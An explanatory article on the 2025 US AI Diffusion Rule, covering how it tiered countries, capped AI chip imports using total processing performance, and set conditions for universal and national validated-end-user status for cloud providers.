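# Privileged status for large US cloud providers under the 2025 AI Diffusion Framework

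## US export controls on AI chips before January 2025

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which lawyers and officials usually call the AI Diffusion Rule, was a US regulation on exports of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, published it on 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office. The rule placed every country in one of three tiers and capped chip imports for most of them. It also created Universal Validated End User authorization ("universal status"), which let holders build data centers in many countries largely outside the caps. Companies from 19 countries, including the United States, could apply, but observers widely expected the status to go mainly to the largest American cloud companies.

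The rule was never put into practice because BIS announced shortly before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline that it would not enforce it. BIS formally repealed most of the rule's text only in November 2026, in a regulation that the law firm Wiley summarized in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Universal status was a response to Chinese companies' continued access to AI chips, a problem that had built up over the previous two years. Although BIS had tightened its controls on the chips twice, these companies could still buy them through other countries or rent them, and US law did not treat renting as an export.

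### Licenses and the reach of US law

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a recipient abroad. Most American goods don't need one. BIS keeps a list of items with both military and civilian uses, and whether a listed item needs a license depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The regulations usually state in advance how officials will approach an application. A "presumption of approval" means they will grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse, and a "presumption of denial" means the applicant must persuade them to grant it. The regulations also contain license exceptions, which allow anyone who meets their terms to export without applying for a license.

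BIS draws these powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS noted in the Federal Register (2024) that the act also exempts it from the usual requirement to propose a rule and take comments before adopting it. BIS has therefore issued its main chip rules as "interim final rules", which take effect before it collects comments.

Most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States, above all in Taiwan, so controls only on exports from the United States would cover few of them. US rules also cover reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another), transfers between parties inside a foreign country, and some goods that never enter the United States. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, BIS claims authority over a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product.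 Nearly every advanced chip meets that description, according to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn. An Nvidia chip can therefore need US permission to be shipped from Taiwan to the United Arab Emirates. According to the same note, BIS's use of these rules had arguably far outpaced its ability to enforce them abroad.

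### Measuring a chip

To control chips by their power, BIS needed a measure that did not depend on brand names. It settled on total processing performance (TPP), which it defined in technical notes to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiplying two numbers and adding a third), in trillions per second. These steps make up most of an AI model's computation. Manufacturers' datasheets count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the datasheet speed. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP is used.

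The usual yardstick for AI computing power is the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Its speed follows from its parts, as Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, works out: 528 matrix units, each performing 1,024 operations per clock cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles a second, come to about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Then

$$989.4 \times 16 \approx 15{,}830$$

which agrees with the common figure of about 15,800 TPP per H100. At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the product stays the same. The one trap is a second, doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips half of the values because they are zero. Anyone who used that speed would get about 31,700, but the technical notes allow only the dense figure.

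BIS set the main threshold for control at 4,800 TPP, and the H100's rating is more than three times that. Chips rated as low as 1,600 also fell under the strictest control if their performance per square millimeter of silicon was high enough. Without this density test, a manufacturer could have avoided the control by selling several small chips in place of one large one.

TPP can be added up across chips, so regulators can use it to set a cap for a company or a whole country. One million TPP is about 63 H100s. Researchers make the same calculation in "H100-equivalents". *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the world's AI chips from the research group Epoch AI, converts each chip model by its dense 8-bit speed, which for most recent chips should give nearly the same answer as TPP. Both measures describe theoretical peak performance and exclude memory and the links between chips, which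 matter a good deal in practice.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS imposed the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It required licenses to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China, and restricted the equipment that Chinese factories would need to make their own. It cited China's military modernization and surveillance as the reasons. Companies later complained that they had too little time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up.

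The 2022 test covered both a chip's processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia quickly designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, to pass it. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the test, as the National Law Review noted, and used TPP and performance density instead.

BIS also extended the license requirement to the other countries under a US arms embargo and to further groups of countries that included much of the Middle East and Central Asia. Applicants could expect approval for destinations not under an arms embargo, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country such as China. For certain uses on behalf of companies headquartered in those places, BIS required a license anywhere in the world.

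The rules did not let a Chinese company avoid the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary. But shipments to many countries, including Malaysia and India, generally needed no license, so officials did not review them beforehand and sellers had to find out who owned the buyer. In January 2025, BIS stated that Chinese companies had been using subsidiaries in such countries to buy controlled chips.

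Smugglers also brought chips into China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate by the researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into the country in 2024, though the uncertainty is large. Epoch AI puts the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, at just over 5 percent of the world's total, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. Smuggling on the 2024 scale would add noticeably to that but still leave China far below the American total.

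### Why renting a chip was not an export

A company that cannot buy AI chips can rent time on them without taking possession of them. It sends data and programs over a network to a data center and receives the results. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, Chinese companies increasingly turned to this kind of remote access after 2022, both because of the controls and because large clusters of chips are expensive and difficult to assemble through intermediaries.

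The legal position on cloud computing rested on a letter that predated the AI boom. In October 2008 someone in the cloud industry asked whether the export rules applied to selling computing capacity over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that the rules cover commodities, software and technology, and that a provider of computing capacity ships none of these to its customer. It sells a service, which is not subject to the rules. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality, and it was not normally the exporter of whatever results a foreign customer took home.

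There were exceptions. Sending controlled software or non-public technical instructions to a customer counted as an export. An American provider also needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist a chemical or biological weapons program anywhere, or missile work in certain countries. Knowledge included being aware of a high probability that the service would do so. Treasury sanctions applied separately. None of these restrictions applied to a Chinese company that wanted to train a commercial language model.

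The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the same view five years later in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned customers who used software on a provider's server without downloading it. BIS answered that the software was not exported, even if the user was a foreign government and the software required a license for such users. That remained the agency's position until the November 2026 rule narrowed it.

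The 2009 letter did suggest another approach. Although BIS could not license the renting of chips, it could license their export and attach conditions on who might rent them. Some computers had left the United States under a license exception that barred nationals of five countries from using them, including over a network. BIS wrote in the letter that this bar still applied if the owner used the computer to sell an uncontrolled service. It exempted cloud systems, however, because nobody could tell which machine in the pool a given user was on.

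### Validated end users

The program BIS used for this purpose, the validated-end-user program, began in 2007 with a different aim. BIS originally vetted a company in China or India once and added it to a public list, and exporters could then send it specified goods without a new license for each shipment. The list included Chinese subsidiaries of the American companies Advanced Micro Devices and Applied Materials. Goods sent to China under the program were for civilian use only, while goods sent to India could also be used for military purposes.

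On 2 October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened a second version of its Validated End User (VEU) program, for data centers. It covered any country to which AI chips needed a license, except those under an arms embargo. Its attraction for operators was predictable supply. According to the bureau's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), a single general authorization would replace many individual licenses.

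In return the operator had to open its business to inspection. The application called for:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it
- any dealings with companies on US restricted-party lists
- plans for physical security, cybersecurity and the vetting of staff
- an account of how much computing power each use would need
- a plan to keep prohibited suppliers out of the supply chain

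The host country's government also had to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be safe. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then decided. It could require the operator to shut out anyone working for a country of concern, or to cap the computing power it sold to such customers. The operator had to report twice a year on its stock of chips, how it was using them and who its customers were, and US officials could visit to check. These conditions on getting the hardware gave the US government the control over renting that the 2009 letter had seemed to rule out.

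The text of the October 2024 version did not favor American companies. It did not test where an applicant had its headquarters or set a fixed limit on the number of chips. Each approval covered particular sites in one country, so a company that wanted to build in another country had to apply again. BIS seems to have planned a small program, since it expected about ten applications.

Three months later, in the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS split this program into two statuses. National status still applied to one company in one country. Universal status would cover a company's data centers in every country outside the bottom tier with a single approval, but only companies from the United States and 18 partner countries could hold it.

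### Who owned the computing power

Such an approval is useful mainly to a company that operates in many countries, and few companies did. Most AI developers do not own their chips. An advanced model runs on tens of thousands of them, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that the upfront cost leads developers to rent from cloud companies. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

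The largest of these suppliers are the "hyperscalers", companies that run very large data centers in many countries. In the United States the word usually means Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and sometimes Oracle. Meta builds on the same scale as the others but has no cloud business. "Neoclouds", of which CoreWeave is the best known, are newer and smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The two groups compete but are also each other's customers. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own clients.

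Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers together owned 63 percent of the world's AI computing power in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025. If the share rose steadily in between, it was about two thirds when BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. In April 2026 Epoch AI still put the share at over 70 percent. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, mostly in chips it designed itself. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running.

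These figures are estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports, and they are less reliable for the earlier years. They include Meta, which has no cloud business, so the share held by companies that rent out chips would be lower without it. Chips are grouped by owner rather than location, so those in a Google data center in Finland count as Google's, and the figures don't show how much of the hyperscalers' capacity was already outside the United States.

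## How the rule sorted countries and capped their chips

The AI Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement for advanced AI chips to every country, including close allies. The worldwide requirement covered chips above the strictest of the 2023 thresholds and computers containing them, while somewhat weaker chips stayed under the older regional requirement. BIS widened its foreign direct product rule to match, so a covered chip made in Taiwan needed US permission wherever it was going.

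In the preamble, the explanatory text before the regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that a worldwide requirement would let officials see where chips went and who used them. BIS also cited Chinese companies' purchases through foreign subsidiaries. It had designed its earlier controls to keep even small numbers of chips out of particular countries. Its new concern was large clusters of chips, which developers need to train the most advanced models.

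BIS planned to examine only some sales. It combined the requirement with exceptions that depended on the destination, where the buyer was headquartered and the size of the order. It expected the rule to generate only about 800 additional filings.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before its formal publication. Companies could use the new exceptions at once, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. Chips already on their way that day under existing orders could still arrive under the old terms until 16 June. Data center operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the most demanding security requirements.

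### The top tier

The 18 partners were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose them because their governments had taken measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and because their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies.

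The preamble does not explain how countries met or failed these criteria. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, described the group as a mix of intelligence partners, close NATO allies and countries with important chip industries. BIS left out Poland, the Baltic states, Portugal and Greece, although they are also NATO members, and some of the excluded governments were angry. Harithas inferred that Washington wanted partners whose controls on re-exporting chips resembled its own. Gibson Dunn gave much the same explanation for the countries left in the middle tier.

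Buyers in the top tier could receive an unlimited number of chips under a new license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). The rule defined the buyer as the owner of the chips. To qualify, the buyer had to be located in a top-tier country, and its headquarters and those of its ultimate parent company also had to be in top-tier countries. A French company could therefore use the exception for a data center in France but not for one in India. An Indian group's French subsidiary could not use it at all.

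The buyer also had to sign a certificate, once, before the first shipment. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation, reproduces the wording. Without permission from BIS, the buyer agreed not to:

- pass the chips to anyone located or headquartered outside the top tier
- send them to users or for uses that US export rules prohibited
- rent them to companies located or headquartered outside the top tier for training the most advanced closed models

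The restriction on renting was narrow. A Finnish cloud company could still rent chips to a Brazilian customer that wanted to train a smaller model or run an existing one. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

### The bottom tier

The most restricted group consisted of Macau and about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cyprus, a member of the European Union. BIS kept its presumption of denial for these countries and for companies based there, so a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia faced the same presumption as one in China.

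### The middle tier and its allocation

All other countries fell into the middle tier, which put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen. For each of them BIS set a country allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. At 15,830 TPP per H100,

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}830} \approx 49{,}900$$

The allocation was the same for every country, whatever the size of its population or economy. It was also cumulative, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. BIS set no figures for later years but planned to review the allocations annually with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

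BIS would presume approval of license applications up to the allocation. Above the allocation, the regulation prescribed a "policy of denial", which on its face is firmer than the presumption of denial for China.

BIS could up to double a country's allocation if its government gave assurances that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a client note from the law firm Perkins Coie, put the doubled allocation at roughly 100,000 high-end chips. The rule included a list for countries that had given such assurances, but the list was empty when the rule came out. A company that wanted its host country to receive more chips could name officials for Washington to contact.

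The rule's main quantities convert as follows:

| Quantity | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country allocation after the maximum increase | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Small-order shipment that the seller had to report beforehand | 3.2 million | 200 |
| Top-tier purchases at which BIS received the certificate | 253 million | 16,000 |

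Harithas estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion and compared them with the roughly 25,000 older A100 chips on which OpenAI is thought to have trained GPT-4. The allocation had about twice as many chips as that cluster but more than six times the computing power, because an A100 is rated at only about 5,000 TPP.

Harithas also argued that the allocation would shrink as chips improved, because it would cover only 21,987 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,192 of its GB300s. But these quantities all have the same TPP, so a country would have lost no computing power by buying the newer models. The allocation would have shrunk only relative to the leading developers' clusters, which were growing while the allocation was fixed until the end of 2027.

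### The small-order exception

License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP), the small-order exception, let each buyer obtain chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million per calendar year without a license. The White House put this at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

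Several conditions made the exception harder to abuse. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. It also had to obtain a statement that the order would not take the buyer over the annual limit, and send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipment. The regulation defined the buyer as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a corporate group could not multiply its limit by ordering through several subsidiaries. The limit of 26.9 million TPP covered all the group's orders under the exception, regardless of country.

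Any number of buyers in a country could use the exception, and their chips did not count toward the country allocation. Thirty unrelated buyers that each imported the maximum in one year would together have imported more than the entire allocation.

### What counted toward the allocation

BIS measured a country's progress by adding up the TPP of the chips that it had licensed for that country since the start of 2025. Several groups of chips stayed outside the total:

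- chips that had arrived before 2025
- chips bought under the small-order exception
- chips for companies with universal or national status
- chips that private companies imported to develop or manufacture controlled chips and computers, or to store them before delivery elsewhere
- powerful graphics cards that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers, which another exception covered

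A chip also stopped counting if its owner lost it, resold it or moved it elsewhere, or if it broke.

The exclusion for companies with special status mattered most. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a question-and-answer web page from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the example of a company that at first has no such status. Every chip licensed to it counts against its host country's allocation. Once the company obtains national status, its new chips count against its own separate ceiling instead. BIS wrote in the rule's preamble that it wanted the allocations to encourage companies to qualify.

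The regulation did not divide a country's allocation among buyers, so the chips would have gone to whoever obtained licenses first. Applicants had to submit a purchase order or an equivalent contract for the quantity they wanted, and licenses generally expired after one year, both of which limited hoarding. BIS promised to publish how much of each allocation remained.

BIS wrote that it would count exports from 13 January, four months before exporters had to comply. Until 15 May, sellers could ship to countries such as Malaysia and India without a license. Because BIS's method was to add up licenses, these shipments would apparently have been left out of the total.

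### Three buyers of 5,000 chips

Suppose a university consortium, a local cloud company and an American neocloud each want 5,000 H100s in the same middle-tier country, and none of them has universal or national status. Each order comes to about 79.2 million TPP, which is about 10% of the country's allocation and nearly three times the small-order limit. Nine orders of this size would fit within the allocation, but a tenth order would exceed it by about 95 chips.

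For the consortium, the result depended on who owned the chips. If a joint body bought all 5,000, it could receive about 1,700 a year under the small-order exception and needed a license for the rest. But if three independent universities each bought and owned a third, each order would come to about 26.4 million TPP, just under the limit. All the chips could then arrive in one year without a license or using any of the country's allocation. The universities could not pool ownership afterwards, because the exception did not cover transfers within a country. Public universities might also have had a problem if BIS had treated the state as their common parent, which the regulation does not address.

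The local cloud company counts as a single owner. It could receive 1,699 chips under the exception and apply for a license for the other 3,301, which would use 6.6 percent of the country's allocation. BIS would presume approval as long as the allocation had room. If the allocation was full, the company could apply for national status or wait. Small orders under the exception would add up to 80.7 million TPP over three years, so the company could receive all 5,000 chips by January 2027 without a license.

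The American neocloud cannot use AIA, because the chips are going to a country outside the top tier. It can use the small-order exception, but chips it has already bought that way in other countries count toward the same limit. Because the neocloud is from a top-tier country, it can also count the chips against another company's limit instead of its own if that company will operate them. Otherwise it needs a license, and the regulation is inconsistent on this point.

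One provision presumes approval, with no cap, for applications to supply companies headquartered in top-tier countries. Another applies the country allocation to chips going to any middle-tier destination. The neocloud's order falls under both. The conflict makes no difference while the country's allocation has room, because BIS would presume approval either way. Once the allocation is full, the first provision still presumes approval, but the second requires BIS to refuse the application.

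The preamble supports the neocloud's position. In it, BIS said it would presume approval for end users "headquartered or located" in the top tier and described the cap as applying to end users based elsewhere. But BIS's later questions and answers state that any chips licensed to a company without special status count against the host country's cap, with no exception for American companies. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) also described the cap as applying to chips destined for middle-tier countries, though it did not discuss the overlap. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) summarized the policy the same way.

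These statements are compatible if counting a chip toward the cap is separate from refusing a license. The neocloud's chips would then have counted against the country's allocation, but BIS would still have presumed approval for its orders after the allocation was full. The local cloud company would have lost room to a competitor that did not need it. This reading fits the preamble best, but it would awkwardly have exempted a neocloud without universal status from a limit on companies that had it, which were required to keep most of their computing power in the top tier. The neocloud would only have had to apply for each license. A cautious neocloud would have planned for the cap. BIS never enforced the rule, so it never had to settle the question.

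### The weights of the most advanced models

The rule also introduced the first US export control on AI model weights, the numerical values that a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. BIS created a new entry on its control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. The control applied worldwide and included foreign models trained on controlled chips.

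The control on model weights did not apply to models whose developers had published the weights. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, so the control would have loosened as open models improved. BIS knew of no published model above the threshold in January 2025.

BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for exporting controlled model weights to companies based outside the top tier. Companies based in the top tier could use License Exception AIA to hold these weights in any country outside the bottom tier if the facility met security requirements. An American cloud company could therefore have stored a controlled model in its own data center in Brazil, while a Brazilian company would have had little chance of obtaining a copy. The rule placed no new restrictions on customers who used the model over a network.

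BIS wrote that the country allocations would let middle-tier buyers develop any model "short of the frontier". The allocation did not by itself put a model of 10<sup>26</sup> operations out of reach. If 49,900 H100s work together at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, the time needed is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{49{,}900 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

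or about two months. One organization would have needed the country's entire allocation in a single cluster, which was unlikely where universities, companies and government agencies all wanted chips. BIS also expected the frontier to move, since leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models several times over each year.

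## How a company obtained validated-end-user status and what it had to do

A company could apply for universal or national status if it wanted more chips in a middle-tier country than the country allocation and the small-order exception allowed. In both cases, the owner of the chips sent BIS a list of the items it wanted to receive and certified that it would follow the 19 conditions in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, an annex to the export regulations. According to the regulation's text in AGORA, a refusal triggered no new license requirement, and the company could still apply for ordinary licenses.

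The procedures differed mainly in how much discretion BIS kept. It promised applicants for universal status a quick decision based on a fixed list of conditions. It could ask applicants for national status for more, including the names of their customers and assurances from a foreign government.

### Universal status

Universal status was open to a chip owner if either the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a top-tier country. License Exception AIA was stricter and required both to be headquartered in one. Read literally, the rule for universal status would have made the Paris-based subsidiary of an Indian group eligible. But such a subsidiary could not have counted on approval, because BIS's summary mentioned only companies headquartered in the top tier and the vetting of owners described below also applied to parents.

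BIS committed to deciding on complete applications within 30 days of receipt, though the words "as appropriate" gave it some flexibility. It could not require anything beyond Supplement No. 10 for approval. This differed markedly from the October 2024 program, for which BIS had promised a "thorough" review (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Universal applicants no longer had to supply a customer list.

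After approval, a company still had to give BIS the address of each new data center 180 days before first shipping chips there. If it filed that notice on the day of approval, it could start shipping about seven months after submitting a complete application. Large data centers usually take longer than that to build, so the notice requirement would seldom have delayed a company that planned ahead. It would have been more likely to delay one that wanted to install chips quickly in an existing building.

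A holder needed only one approval, but it also had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips from one country to another under the authorization or building in a country that its earlier notices had not mentioned. BIS could then require a license for the transfer or set further conditions for that country.

The company that owned the chips often did not run them. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its questions and answers that one company might own the building, another guard it, and a third manage the computers. If the chips' owner could not vouch for all the conditions itself, it had to name the other companies involved and submit their signed certifications. An operator that did not own the chips needed its own universal status.

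The rule on operators prevented some partnerships. For example, an Indian company whose parent was also outside the top tier could not obtain universal status. An American cloud company with chips at a site in India would therefore have had to run them itself or find an operator from a top-tier country. It could still have rented the building from an Indian landlord, as long as the landlord certified the conditions under its own control. But the new provisions did not define "operator", so it was unclear how much work a landlord could do before becoming one.

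### National status

National status was open to companies from any country outside the bottom tier, including American companies that did not want or could not get universal status. Each approval covered one country and capped the chips the holder could have there. An owner that planned sites in Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia needed three approvals, and if a different company operated a site, it also needed its own approval for that country.

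The provision on national applications set no deadline like the 30-day one for universal status. BIS could add requirements beyond those in Supplement No. 10, depending on the location and its risks. Gibson Dunn expected an intensive process with review by several agencies, and noted that the criteria alone filled more than two pages of small print in the Federal Register.

Applicants for national status still had to supply the customer list that the October 2024 program had required, and companies that held the status had to update it twice a year. A local cloud company therefore had to disclose its sales prospects to a foreign government, while a competitor with universal status did not.

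The regulation was inconsistent about the role of governments. Its main provision on national status allowed the United States to seek assurances from the government of the country where the data center would be, but Supplement No. 10 made middle-tier companies eligible only if their own government had an arrangement with the United States. An Indian company that wanted to build in Kenya might therefore have depended on both India and Kenya. If either side later canceled an arrangement, BIS could revoke the national approvals based on it and could also stop universal holders from operating in the country.

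BIS required only national applicants to explain how they would verify that their chips had stayed in the approved country. It suggested measuring how long a chip took to answer a signal from a secure server nearby. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 400 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometers away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method works only if the server's location is certain and the reply comes from the chip being checked.

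| | Universal status | National status |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Chip owners from top-tier countries | Chip owners from any country outside the bottom tier |
| Coverage | All countries outside the bottom tier | One country per approval |
| Time for a decision | 30 days from a complete application, "as appropriate" | No deadline in the same provision |
| Conditions for approval | Supplement No. 10 only | Supplement No. 10, plus others depending on the location |
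| Agreement between governments | Not needed to apply | Possible, and apparently necessary for middle-tier companies |
| Customer list | Not required | With the application and twice a year |
| Proof that chips stayed in the country | Not required | Required with the application |
| Limit on chips | Percentages of the company's own total | A ceiling for each company in each country |

### Owners, suppliers and staff

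Supplement No. 10 applied to both statuses, and many of its conditions extended to the holder's parents and subsidiaries. An applicant needed a record of meeting security standards at large data centers and obeying US export law, or a credible plan for doing so. It also needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to respect them. Newcomers could therefore apply without a record.

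The conditions on Chinese links were the most detailed. The company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced network equipment from companies headquartered in the bottom tier. It also had to remove equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, lists as security threats. These include equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which many middle-tier carriers use. An American cloud company had probably avoided most of these suppliers already, while a telecommunications group in Southeast Asia or the Gulf might have had to replace part of its network.

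Applicants and their affiliates could not have ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies, and joint research counted as a tie. They also had to follow US restrictions on investing in sensitive Chinese technology, even if those restrictions did not otherwise apply to them. An Emirati group with a stake in a Chinese AI developer, for example, could have had to choose between keeping the stake and obtaining the status.

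The company had to report joint ventures with bottom-tier companies, and any shares or debt that such companies held in it. Stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, were exempt, but only if the company's shares traded mainly on an exchange in a top-tier country. A company whose shares traded mainly in Mumbai or Abu Dhabi had no exemption. For a company worth $3 trillion, $1 million is about 0.00003 percent of the shares, and listed companies often do not know who holds stakes that small.

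BIS also assessed whether anyone in a bottom-tier country could influence the company. It borrowed the test from the rules for American contractors that handle classified information, and added checks on the company's finances, its managers' connections and any history of unauthorized technology transfer.

The company had to vet staff before letting them enter a data center without an escort. It had to exclude anyone who had worked for a bottom-tier government, military or intelligence service, or for a company on a US restricted-party list. This ruled out former engineers at Huawei, for example, which has been on such a list since 2019. The company had to check people who had worked for other Chinese companies more closely. Because Cyprus was in the bottom tier, the text also excluded former Cypriot civil servants, though BIS almost certainly did not intend this.

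### Security at the data centers

The most expensive conditions were probably those in paragraphs 14 and 15, on the security of buildings, computers and AI models. Applicants had to certify that they would meet these, and the staff vetting in paragraph 18, by 15 January 2026, so they could apply in early 2025 before finishing the work.

Paragraph 14 used FedRAMP High as its baseline. FedRAMP is the program through which the US government vets cloud services before federal agencies use them, and High was its strictest level, meant for data whose exposure or loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. That level consisted of about 400 security controls from a federal catalog, NIST 800-53, covering areas such as access, encryption, backup and incident response. BIS singled out nine further items from the catalog, including test break-ins at the facility and practical exercises for staff.

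Holders needed an outside assessor to attest every year that they met the controls. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP and to have taken a cloud company through certification at the High level. Holders apparently did not need a FedRAMP authorization, which has usually required a cloud company to find a federal agency as a sponsor. The requirement was therefore feasible for a foreign company with no US government customers, though it would have had to compete for a limited number of assessors.

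The buildings had to satisfy physical requirements as well:

- parts of the Defense Department's construction standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence
- no windows in the server areas
- a roving guard at all hours, or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes
- hardware and software to detect tampering
- procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips

The last of these was hard to meet by engineering alone, since the host country's government was among those that could seize chips.

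Paragraph 15 added protections for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The company had to keep the weights on machines that held no other organization's data, and limit how fast information could leave those machines through each connection. If the permitted speed was high enough to extract the weights within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow interface that the company had reviewed to guard against theft.

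The six-month test was stricter than it sounds. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 trillion bytes. Six months are about 15.8 million seconds, so the threshold would be

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{1.58 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}} \approx 127{,}000\ \text{bytes per second}$$

At about 4 bytes per token (a word fragment that a language model produces), this is roughly 32,000 tokens per second. A service answering 1,000 people at once, at 50 tokens per second each, would exceed it, so almost any popular model would have needed the narrow interface. Commercial developers mostly offered their models that way already, so the burden would have fallen more on their own engineers' connections.

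The company also had to protect chips outside the building. It had to agree on a shipment plan with its supplier, record who held the chips at each stage and report thefts or losses within 30 days. For old chips, it needed a disposal procedure that US officials could verify.

### Reports, audits and revocation

Holders had to file two reports, each twice a year. The first, due every January and July, covered the chips received under the status, the dates of receipt and, for national holders, the customers. The second, due every February and August, covered the chips owned by the whole corporate group at each facility, including those it had lost, resold or moved. BIS needed the second report to check the percentage limits on universal holders, which depended on a company's worldwide total.

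The company had to monitor its own compliance, tell BIS if it stopped meeting any condition and keep its records for five years. US officials could examine the records and visit the sites. The company also had to make sure that nobody used the chips for prohibited purposes, including censorship and unlawful surveillance. For a cloud company, this meant monitoring how its customers used them, although Supplement No. 10 did not specify how to do so.

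BIS could punish violations by revoking the status in one country or worldwide, refusing licenses or applying other penalties. Worldwide revocation threatened universal holders most, since a failure at one site could end their access for projects in dozens of countries. The new provisions set no expiry date for either status. According to BIS's *Validated End-User Program FAQs*, approvals under the earlier program for China and India also had no time limit, but the government could amend or revoke them at any time. Companies in that program could also submit draft applications for comment and ask the reviewing committee to reconsider a refusal.

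### What federal contractors already had

Before the AI Diffusion Rule, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already sold the US government cloud services with FedRAMP High authorization. They had written the security plans, trained the staff and worked with accredited assessors. They also had large export compliance departments and experience with the government's rules on foreign ownership.

A FedRAMP authorization was a considerable head start, but it applies only to a particular cloud service and the facilities behind it, which for the most sensitive federal work are generally in the United States. Supplement No. 10 applied to the data centers a holder operated under the status, including any in Brazil or Malaysia. Even Microsoft would have had to extend the controls to foreign sites, check the buildings against the Defense Department standard and vet local employees. Meta, which has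 no cloud business, would have had less to build on than the other hyperscalers.

A newcomer had to document several hundred controls, change its systems where they fell short, set up continuous monitoring and pass an assessment, all for the first time. Rough industry estimates for a first authorization at the High level run from about one million dollars to several million, and from about a year to 18 months or longer. They vary widely with the size of the system and the quality of its existing security, and exclude physical work on the buildings and replacing Chinese network equipment, which could have cost far more.

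The cost of a security program alone would not have kept out a serious competitor. Harithas estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, a $5 million security program would have equaled 0.4 percent of the cost of a 50,000-chip cluster and 4 percent of the cost of a 5,000-chip cluster, a larger share for small operators but still modest.
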